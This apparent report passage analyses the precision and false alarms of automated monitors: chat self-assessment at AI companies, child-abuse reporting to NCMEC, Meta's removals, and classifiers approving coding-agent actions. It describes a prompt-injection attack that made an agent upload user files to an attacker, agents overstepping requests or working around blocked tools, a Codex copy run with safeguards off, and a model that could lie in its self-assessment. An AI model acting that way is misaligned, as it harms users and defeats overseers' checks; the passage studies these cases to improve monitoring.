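| | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 7,800 | 780 | 78 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,990 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 44% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
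| Lift | 44 | 72 | 77 |

Every column has about 10,000 false alarms. At six minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours, or a day's work for 125 people. The flags are still very informative: if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a flagged conversation is 72 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. Reviewers would then have to consider only about 1% of the traffic, far less than with a monitor that flags nearly everything. But staff at a large service still couldn't read every flag, so they need the priority score to decide where to start.

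凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system also groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to the safety team. This works well for small accounts. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a user who has 20 in a day has about a 0.1% chance of three or more false alarms. But a business customer with 10,000 harmless conversations can expect about 100 false alarms. High-risk flags should be rarer than that, but a fixed threshold would still single out the biggest customers. The share of an account's conversations that Claude flags is a fairer measure.

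The best evidence for self-assessment is what it has found in practice. Zhang and colleagues write that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A comparison with an existing classifier can't capture such discoveries. In one case, 凤凰网 reports, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In another, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

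The method also seems to work on kinds of misuse that Claude was not trained to flag. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the share of such conversations that Claude caught hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. In AutoMonitor-Bench, by contrast, a small model trained to spot insecure code became worse at spotting other misbehaviour. Model size may partly explain the difference. Across four models, the share of violations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

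Self-assessment is much less useful for blocking harmful requests as they arrive. In a test of real-time blocking, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which wording triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers get no such feedback.

Innocent users don't get any feedback either. They can appeal a ban, but not a high priority score they have never seen. Asking Claude may not help. Brinsa describes a study in which two researchers questioned several chatbots between December 2025 and March 2026 about human review and police reports. Two versions of Claude answered that the model had no way to flag or report a conversation. Self-assessment went into use a few months later, so a user who gets the same answer today would be misinformed. A version of ERNIE, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, promised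 that human moderators would review threats of violence in real time, but under its terms of service the company isn't required to review anything.

Self-assessment has two weaknesses that more computing power won't fix. Claude learned to assess itself from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is likely to share that model's blind spots. Self-assessment also depends on Claude's honesty. It has caught Claude taking actions that users hadn't authorised, but a model that set out to deceive a user could also lie in its assessment.

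### Warnings, pauses and rerouting

A company needs much stronger evidence of a violation to call the police than to send a warning, because a needless police visit does far more harm than a needless warning. Under the threshold described earlier, the evidence required to act increases with the harm a false alarm would do.

OpenAI has introduced several of these milder responses. When someone tries to find child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT now displays a warning and tells the person where to get help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a permanent ban or a report to the authorities.

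OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company may temporarily suspend an account after ChatGPT has ended several chats. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's already receive an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence.

Acting only after several flags protects users from a single mistake, but not users whose harmless habits keep setting off the monitor. If a crime novelist describes murders every day, the monitor might make the same mistake five times, and an automatic rule would count the flags as five separate pieces of evidence. A person who read the chats would probably see the mistake right away.

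Better classifiers reduce the need for such compromises. OpenAI estimates that its new image classifier for child abuse material flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool and finds roughly the same number of abusive ones, so each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct. One company that tried the classifier, fal, reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another, invideo AI, said a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. That figure does not measure precision, because a company may decide not to ban a user even when the flag is correct.

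A company can also reroute a flagged query to a different model, such as one with weaker hacking skills, instead of refusing it. An innocent user then gets a worse answer rather than none, but may not realise that the model has changed and may assume the answer is the best available. A safety researcher comparing models could even publish results for the wrong one. The company can avoid this by telling users when it switches models, although attackers would then also learn that they had triggered the filter.

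Cybersecurity shows why filters get in the way of legitimate research. Anthropic's framework for the safeguards on its Fable models lists debugging malware and getting past antivirus software among offensive activities. Attackers do these things, but so do people who study malware or test a company's defences with its permission. A filter that blocked everything on the list would stop both groups. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the two groups can send identical requests that differ only in who is asking and whether they have permission.

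Self-assessment can take permission into account. According to 凤凰网, an administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction saying that a user is doing legitimate research on a particular open-source program. Claude then doesn't flag work on that program but still flags attacks on anything else. This is better than exempting the researcher from monitoring altogether, but someone has to decide who qualifies, and researchers without an institution behind them may find it harder to get approval.

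### The missing counts

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many of their users' conversations they flag. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* does give other figures for the first half of 2026, including 126,597 reports to NCMEC, which the law requires, and 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files. OpenAI discloses much less about the actions it chooses to take. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October announcement contained no count of chats ended, accounts suspended or accounts banned.

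Without these numbers, the police referrals show that companies exercise discretion, but not that excessive flagging forced them to. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with the 200 referrals having come from 400 accounts that reviewers considered seriously worrying, or from 40,000. If there were 400, OpenAI reported half of them to the police, and its criteria probably decided most cases. If there were 40,000, it reported only one in 200, and the outcome would have depended heavily on which accounts reviewers happened to open and how they felt about them.

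Anthropic has published one count of flagged transcripts, but it covers contractors and the company's own staff rather than ordinary users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that stopped the system from blocking dangerous biological content and from logging flagged traffic, so reviewers had no flags to act on. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. That is about nine for every million exchanges, although one transcript can contain many exchanges. A monitor for a narrow, serious harm can evidently be very selective, but the figure can't be applied to broader rules or to the general public.

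OpenAI has promised more information in a Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and every six months after that. The first edition will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or ended chats, or referrals by country. It has promised only "meaningful findings", which it will choose itself.

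## Automated abuse reports and removals on large platforms

Social networks and other large platforms have monitored their users' content automatically for much longer than AI companies have monitored chats. A flag can lead the platform to remove a post or, in cases of suspected child sexual abuse, to send a report that may reach the police. Many of these flags are wrong, and some reports based on correct flags leave out information the police would need to act.

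### How a report reaches the police

American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse to the CyberTipline, run since 1998 by NCMEC, the national clearing house. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended this duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, in which someone contacts a child for sexual purposes. Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, told senators on NCMEC's behalf that companies only have to report what they actually know about. They don't have to search for abuse or include useful details. The law punishes companies that knowingly fail to report but not those that report too much, which creates the same one-sided pressure Takáts described in banking.

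NCMEC's staff label new images, and its software recognises them when they appear again. NCMEC also tries to work out where the offence took place so that it can refer the report to the right police force. In the United States this is often one of the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, groups of police agencies that specialise in such cases. If a report contains too little information, or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported, NCMEC marks it as "informational" instead of referring it.

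The CyberTipline received 20.5 million reports in 2024, of which 13.8 million came from Meta. It received 21.3 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and Meta's share fell from two-thirds to about half. About 77% of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 of them, or one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger.

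The totals are a poor measure of how much abuse takes place. They fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but Souras, NCMEC's chief legal officer, told Congress that NCMEC had expected a drop because Meta had started to bundle reports of the same viral image. Even in 2025, only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted were unique. NCMEC's figures for how it handled the reports are also hard to interpret. It says it referred more than 18.8 million reports and marked more than 4.5 million as informational, but together these exceed the number it received that year.

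### Amazon's million false alarms

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models. Its software compared them with a database of known abuse material and flagged 1,098,047 items. Amazon removed them all from the training data and reported them to NCMEC. Amazon said it had used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star.

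People at Amazon later reviewed the flagged items. In a letter to Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that only 4,376 were abuse material. The scanner's precision was therefore 0.4%. The false alarms made up about 5% of all reports the CyberTipline received in 2025.

Even so, the scanner was quite selective. If Amazon scanned at least two billion items, it flagged no more than one in 1,800. If it also caught at least half of the abuse material, a flagged item was over 900 times as likely to be abuse as a random one (a lift of 900). Such flags are an excellent way to choose items for human review. Amazon's mistake was to send them to NCMEC without that review. At ten seconds per item, checking them all would have taken about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work.

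Amazon already has human reviewers verify matches on its photo storage service. It reported 21,437 images from that service in 2025.

At the time, NCMEC complained instead that it couldn't act on Amazon's reports because they didn't say where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. If Amazon had only added those details, investigators would have received more than a million leads, nearly all of them worthless, while removing only the false alarms would have left NCMEC with 4,376 genuine reports and no way to trace the images. Amazon has now retracted the false reports and supplied web addresses for the genuine ones where it could. People also check its detections on public web pages before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

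Other companies mainly had to add information to their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises what NCMEC told Grassley in March 2026. More than 90% of reports from xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, were at first unusable because they contained too little information about the user, though the company later resubmitted all of them with more. At the dating app Grindr, the share of reports that included any location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. A stricter threshold would have reduced the number of such reports without making the remaining ones easier to investigate.

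### Meta's "junk" tips

In February 2026, American investigators said in testimony and interviews that many of Meta's AI-generated tips were "junk". In a letter to Grassley the following month, NCMEC said that Meta had sent duplicates, violent content unrelated to children, and false alarms from a classifier that estimates users' ages. NCMEC also found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million reports about enticement and trafficking, many of which police couldn't pursue. According to The Washington Times (2026), police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports didn't contain enough information to open an investigation.

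Meta (2026) replied that NCMEC's account left out more than 100 technical improvements since May 2024. It acknowledged most of the specific faults but said it had fixed them. Meta said that expanded scanning on Instagram had caused the duplicates in mid-2025, and that an error in how it bundled files had attached gory images to unrelated reports.

NCMEC and Meta disagree about the age classifier. Suppose two Instagram users who both say they are adults exchange sexual messages, and the classifier estimates that one of them is 15. This may be a serious crime, but if the classifier is wrong, Meta has reported two adults for a private conversation. NCMEC described the problem as false positives. Meta described it as poor explanation, since police had said they couldn't persuade a judge to let them request records because the reports didn't show why Meta believed the user was a minor. Meta has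 since added users' profile texts and at least 30 messages to such reports. It also labels cases in which the classifier is the only evidence of the user's age.

More context helps police judge a case, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Meta's letter gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem remains. The label might be the most useful change, because police can now separate out the cases that rest on an estimate.

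Meta also blamed NCMEC for part of the high volume of reports. In September 2025, the two organizations had introduced a report category for sexual messages to a child without aggravating factors. NCMEC was supposed to mark these reports as informational, but Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them straight to the task forces. Correcting the error cut the number of reports the task forces received about matters other than abuse images by about 45%.

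If that figure is right, a large part of the junk came from the pipeline losing the low-priority label Meta had given the reports, not from a weak monitor or careless reviewers. But the category had existed for only a few months, so the error can't explain complaints about earlier tips. The investigators who spoke in February may also have been describing tips from before the correction.

The faults in these reports need different remedies:

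| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Harmless images that Amazon's scanner matched to known abuse | A second check before reporting |
| Missing details | Grindr's reports without a location | Better records of accounts and locations |
| Missing explanation | Meta's estimate that a self-declared adult is a child | The evidence behind the estimate |
| Duplicate | Thousands of reports of one viral image | Bundling |
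| Wrong priority | Less serious messages that NCMEC sent straight to police | Correct labels and routing |

In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned had significantly improved their reporting. TikTok, for instance, had sharply reduced its reports of irrelevant content, after earlier telling NCMEC that it had other priorities. But the committee's summary mostly lists the steps the companies took and doesn't give the share of reports that police can now use. NCMEC also depends on the companies' goodwill, and Amazon helps to fund it and has a seat on its board. Police records of how many tips are closed for lack of information would be better evidence.

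### Why police may need a warrant

Police often can't open the file attached to a tip right away. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a platform's employee has already looked at a file, police can generally look at it too, because they learn nothing the company didn't already know. But if only software has examined the file, opening it may count as a new search, which requires a warrant. At least one federal appeals court has treated the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as part of the government, so its staff can face the same restriction.

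In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to images that Google employees had classified as child abuse. Nobody at Google opened the attachments before the company reported them. An investigator then opened them without a warrant, and a federal appeals court ruled that this violated the Constitution. Other appeals courts have allowed police to open files after a match, so whether police need a warrant depends partly on which court has jurisdiction.

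These cases concerned copies of images that a person had seen before. When a classifier flags a new image, possibly no one at the company has seen any copy of it, so police probably have an even weaker argument for opening it without a warrant. Police can apply for a warrant, but this takes time, and the tip must contain enough evidence to convince a judge. If the tip is too vague, police may be unable to open the image to find out whether the tip matters.

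The simplest solution is for someone at the company to view the file and say so in the report. This removes most false alarms, and it often removes the need for a warrant to open the file. But it is expensive and exposes more employees to disturbing images.

Congress can't easily solve the problem by ordering companies to search for abuse. A company that searches on the government's orders may become the government's agent, and courts could then throw out the evidence because nobody had a warrant for the original search. This is one reason the law requires companies to report abuse but not to look for it.

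### How officers choose among tips

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff at platforms and NCMEC, for a 2024 study of the CyberTipline. Officers said they had more tips than they could investigate and struggled to tell which ones mattered. Two tips might each describe one uploaded image and look equally serious, even though investigating them could uncover a person abusing a child at home in one case and nothing in the other.

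The researchers attributed much of this to the reports themselves. Platforms left important fields empty, including the one that shows whether an employee had viewed the file. Some platforms didn't mark images as memes, which people often share out of outrage or as a bad joke. They also found that NCMEC had been slow to improve its software, partly because it couldn't match technology companies' salaries for engineers.

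The handling of these reports has improved in several ways. Bundling keeps many viral images out of the queue. In 2025 NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files with details such as whether an image shows violence or an infant, and police can sort their queues by these labels. Since January 2026 police have been able to send seized images to NCMEC electronically instead of mailing hard drives, which should help it identify victims sooner.

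But the tips have also become harder to sort. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in 2025 to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877. NCMEC says the new reporting duty is revealing how common these crimes are. Software can quickly recognise a known image and put it aside, but a conversation between an adult and a child is nearly always new, so someone has to read it to find out whether the two are about to meet.

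When police can't judge how serious a tip is, they may have to start with the tips that contain enough information to investigate. A child's chance of being found then depends on how well the platform keeps its records. According to The Washington Times, 93% of the reports Grindr had marked as high priority lacked a location, so police would have had trouble acting on those tips even if they had ranked them carefully.

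### OpenAI's image classifier

Matching finds only copies of images that someone has already identified. Companies need classifiers to find new abuse images, but classifier makers have published very little about error rates. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms have relied on very few such tools. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new classifier. A model card describes how a model was built and tested and where it falls short.

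In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free moderation software, describes what it says is the first model card for a classifier of child abuse images. According to ROOST, the card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in real traffic.

The main reason is that abuse images are much rarer in real traffic than in a balanced test set. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000 would have a precision of 99.9% if half the images showed abuse, but only 0.9% if one in 100,000 did. An operator that planned its staffing around the test result would have more than a hundred times as many flags to review as it expected.

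OpenAI's comparison on images that users had uploaded is more informative than a balanced test. The new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool and find about as much abuse, so at most about 52% of the existing tool's flags can have been correct. But the comparison doesn't determine the new classifier's precision in live traffic, which would be about 10% if the old tool's was 5%, and 77% if it was 40%. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of flags, but that figure covers only high-confidence flags at one company, so it doesn't establish the classifier's overall precision either.

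ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The weakness on the youngest children is worrying because they can't report the abuse themselves. ROOST built the classifier into its own software, and one of Rodriguez's co-authors works there, so their praise for the model card isn't fully independent. But they are right that an operator that knows a classifier's weak spots can send more of those cases to a person.

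OpenAI offers the classifier for free, but only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. This requirement makes it harder to repeat Amazon's mistake of sending unreviewed flags to the authorities.

### Meta's retreat from automatic removals

When a platform removes a post automatically, no police officer or NCMEC analyst reviews the flag first. In January 2025 Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had been removing too much. He reported that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what users posted, and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes.

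A precision of 80% to 90% would be excellent for flags that go to a reviewer, but it is much less impressive for automatic removals. At two million removals a day, 200,000 to 400,000 would be wrong, each affecting a user who broke no rules. Those users can usually appeal, and EU law requires platforms to give reasons and hear appeals, but many people won't appeal over a single post.

Meta kept its automatic searches for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious ones, it said it would generally wait for someone to report a post before acting. It also said it would require more confidence before removing content, and would use language models as a second check in some cases.

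This division is sensible if a false alarm does about the same harm in each category, because missing a terrorist threat is much worse than missing an insult. But Meta had also changed who faces enforcement, by replacing a selection rule based on a classifier's score with one based partly on who complains. Insults in a public argument will attract complaints, while members of a group who all enjoy mocking the same person may never report one another.

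Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025 suggest that the change reduced mistakes but let through somewhat more harmful content. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, a relative increase of between 29% and 50%. Meta attributed the increases at least partly to users posting more such content, and one quarter of data is too little to separate that from the effect of weaker enforcement.

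Meta's mistakes could have halved without its monitors becoming more accurate, because a company that removes half as many posts at the same precision will make half as many wrongful removals. Precision is the better measure, and Meta later put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. The Facebook figure is above Kaplan's range of 80% to 90% and the Instagram figure is within it, so Meta's accuracy may have improved, but probably by much less than the drop in mistakes suggests. Precision also doesn't account for the harmful posts that Meta no longer looks for.

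### Extra review for prominent accounts

Long before 2025, Meta protected some users from its mistakes more than others. Its cross-check programme gave posts by selected politicians, celebrities, journalists and business partners an additional review before removal. It also exempted some users from certain penalties. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents, that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. Meta's staff reviewed less than a tenth of the posts that the programme set aside, so the company often did not enforce its rules on them.

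Meta asked its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, to examine its cross-check programme. In its December 2022 opinion, the board explained why a company would want such a programme. Meta had told the board that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would produce a million mistakes daily. But the board found that the programme served business interests more than Meta's stated commitment to human rights. Decisions on the selected accounts took more than five days on average, and the posts usually stayed up during the period when most people would see them.

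Meta's cross-check is a documented case of selective enforcement based on users' status. If two users posted the same violating image and the monitor correctly flagged both, Meta could remove one post at once and leave the other up for days because the user who posted it was on a list. Users could not discover this from the published rules, which were the same for everyone.

A large audience is a good reason to review a post sooner and more carefully, but not to leave it up while it waits in a queue. The usual defence of leaving it up is that a wrongful removal does more harm when the author has a large audience, but so does a harmful post that stays up. If both harms are ten times as great for a celebrity, the cost-based threshold, C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss), is the same as for anyone else.

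Meta had already begun to offer a second review to other users, choosing posts by factors such as their likely reach and the probability that the flag was wrong. This is a fairer way to use scarce reviewers, because an unknown user's post can qualify. But it still favours people with large audiences, and in 2022 Meta kept its list of privileged accounts alongside it.

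## How to build a monitor that still separates cases

An operator can get fewer and better flags by checking fewer actions, adding a more careful second stage, giving the monitor better evidence, or setting the threshold to fit the time reviewers have. Ranking the remaining flags helps, and a mild response limits the harm from wrong ones. Most of the measurements come from coding agents, because Anthropic and OpenAI spent 2026 replacing permission prompts with software that decides whether to allow an action.

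### Checking fewer actions

A monitor can avoid some false alarms by not checking actions that are unlikely to do damage. Claude Code's auto mode, now the starting mode on every plan according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sorts actions into three tiers by the damage they could do. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead unchecked, because version control lets the user review them later. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

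A sandbox reduces the number of checks by limiting which files and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic added one to Claude Code that denied network access and confined changes to the project folder. Permission prompts fell by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also works in a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but a separate agent reviewed them instead and denied seven.

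The drawback is that nobody checks what happens inside the boundary. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's goal was clear but the agent had to guess how far it could go. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the classifier did not check. When the command-line tool they expected was missing, agents often achieved the same effect by editing project files directly. Auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions overall and 93% in clean-up tasks, where these workarounds mattered most.

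Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier blocked about 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks a block didn't indicate whether an action was dangerous. Ordinary work is less ambiguous, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since the April test. But the result shows that checking fewer actions doesn't make a monitor selective if it can't determine what the user meant.

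Allowlists, which list actions or destinations that need no check, can also let through more than intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. An outsider reported an attack in which a file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The address was on the list, so nothing stopped the upload. Anthropic now treats approving an address as allowing everything that can be done through it, and Cowork accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

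Users' own allow lists can be even broader. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file at OpenAI that always let Codex start another copy of itself with its safeguards off. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that permits every Python command.

### Specific rules and the facts they need

Auto mode's classifier has more than twenty specific block rules instead of a general instruction to stop dangerous behaviour. They cover actions like mass-deleting cloud storage, switching off logs, searching for passwords and skipping a safety check on a shared system. According to Anthropic, it also has rules for deciding what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the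 agent tried to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

A specific rule is useful only if the monitor has the facts to apply it. To apply a rule against publishing confidential code, for example, the monitor needs information on whether the destination is public. Anthropic therefore gave the classifier this information. It also shows the classifier whether a project contains unsaved work before a command that might discard that work. In Apollo Research's tests with synthetic attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after these and related changes. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

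Anthropic doesn't give the false alarm rate before and after the changes, so part of the improvement could come from the classifier blocking more of everything. But knowing where the data is going should also help it separate leaks from routine uploads.

### What a second stage gains and loses

Auto mode's classifier has two stages. In the first, a language model gives a one-word answer and is told to block when in doubt. If it answers "block", the same model rereads the same material and reasons about it before making the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's request.

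The table shows the results and applies them to 10,000 actions, 50 of them violations. The figure of 50 is an assumption, because Anthropic doesn't publish a base rate.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| **In 10,000 actions with 50 violations** | | |
| Violations blocked | 47 | 41 or 42 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 846 | 40 |
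| Flag rate | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Precision | 5% | 51% |
| Lift | 10 | 102 |

The second stage makes each block about ten times as likely to be correct. Even with only five violations in 10,000 actions, precision would rise from 0.5% to 9%. The extra reasoning also takes fairly little compute, since it runs on only about 9% of actions and most of the material is still in memory from the first stage.

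The cascade also misses more violations. With 50 violations, the second stage removes about 806 false alarms and lets through five more violations, or one for every 155 false alarms removed. By the cost-based threshold, the second stage is worth using unless a miss is more than 155 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss could well be that bad if the agent leaks a company's secrets. Anthropic has since put such leaks in a category of "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

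The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Across that range, precision in the example would fall only from 53% to 47%, because it depends much more on the false positive rate. Even a 30% miss rate would be far lower than that of the testers described earlier, who approved 86% of dangerous commands, though the two tests used different commands.

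Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. The classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

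The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approval and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in files. When Anthropic also showed it the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, misses fell to their lowest level, but the classifier blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

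### Watching what a command does

Some dangerous actions look exactly like safe ones. The command `make clean` runs whatever clean-up steps a project's author has written. In one project it might delete temporary files, and in another the source code. A monitor that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart, and a second stage that reads the same text won't help.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. CAPER saves the state of a sandbox, runs the command there without network access, and records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model, the approver, reads a short summary of these effects. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, CAPER restores the saved state and tells the agent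 why.

The test used 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a matching safe task with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows how one approver performed when given different information.

| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
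| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The full conversation reduced harm but made the approver block even more of the safe twins. Asking a model to predict the effects didn't reduce these false alarms, since a prediction left the approver unsure. Observing the effects nearly eliminated them, and the approver blocked only one of 102 safe twins. The approver did even better when it saw the observed effects without the conversation, perhaps because a deleted source file is suspicious whatever the user and the agent have said.

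That last result probably wouldn't hold for tasks where the user wants something deleted. The hidden harms here were also the kind that a record of file changes reveals most clearly. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, CAPER cut harmful outcomes from 19.7% without any approval to 6.7%. But the share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because it declined or stopped to ask more often. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, but Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so this doesn't test the product as Anthropic ships it.

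CAPER adds about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, and raises the approver's cost from $0.017 to $0.019 per task. A more serious limitation is that CAPER can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. Someone who knows about the test run could also write a tool that behaves well in the sandbox and does its damage later, and neither benchmark includes such an attacker.

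### Setting a false alarm budget

A false alarm budget is the largest share of harmless cases that an operator can afford to flag. Gao sets the threshold by solving a constrained problem:

maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α

Here t is the threshold, R₁ is the share of violations that the monitor flags, R₀ is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and α is the limit on false alarms. The operator first sets α and then chooses the t that catches the most violations within that limit.

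The false alarm budget has to apply to the unit a reviewer examines, which is usually a whole run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step. Suppose an operator has 100,000 harmless runs a day and time to review 400 false alarms. The budget is then 0.4% of runs. If each run has 20 independent steps, that allows a false alarm rate of only 0.02% per step. An operator who applied the 0.4% to each step instead would flag 7.7% of harmless runs, or 7,700 a day.

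Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that auto mode's classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a classifier that checked about 26 independent actions per session would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions even if every action were harmless. Someone would have to examine the denials to know how many stopped something dangerous.

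To find the threshold, an operator can collect harmless runs that played no part in training, note the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. The minimum number of independent runs is

m ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

where δ is the accepted chance that the threshold breaks the budget. With δ at 5%, a budget of 10% needs 29 runs, the 5% budget mentioned earlier needs 59, and a budget of 0.4% needs about 750. With the bare minimum, the threshold has to equal the highest harmless score in the sample, so one odd but harmless run can push it above most violations. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent harmless cases were available. The procedure refused to set a threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Its false positive rate of zero was therefore not an achievement.

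Even a threshold set with enough runs may not work on new traffic. In another test, Gao set thresholds to flag at most 10% of harmless cases, but they flagged 18.7% to 20%, apparently because the new cases differed from those used to set the thresholds. Operators therefore need to keep measuring false alarms after deployment.

Coarse scores can also stop a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a system that warns of agent failures by sorting runs into a limited number of risk levels. With a budget of 10%, it raised no alerts in 25 of 48 experiments, because successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that even flagging only that level would have exceeded the budget. In its best case, the system caught 83.7% of failures at a false positive rate of 8.8%.

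A budget of 5% or 10% is common in research, but the right figure depends on what an alarm does. Alarms pay for themselves only if

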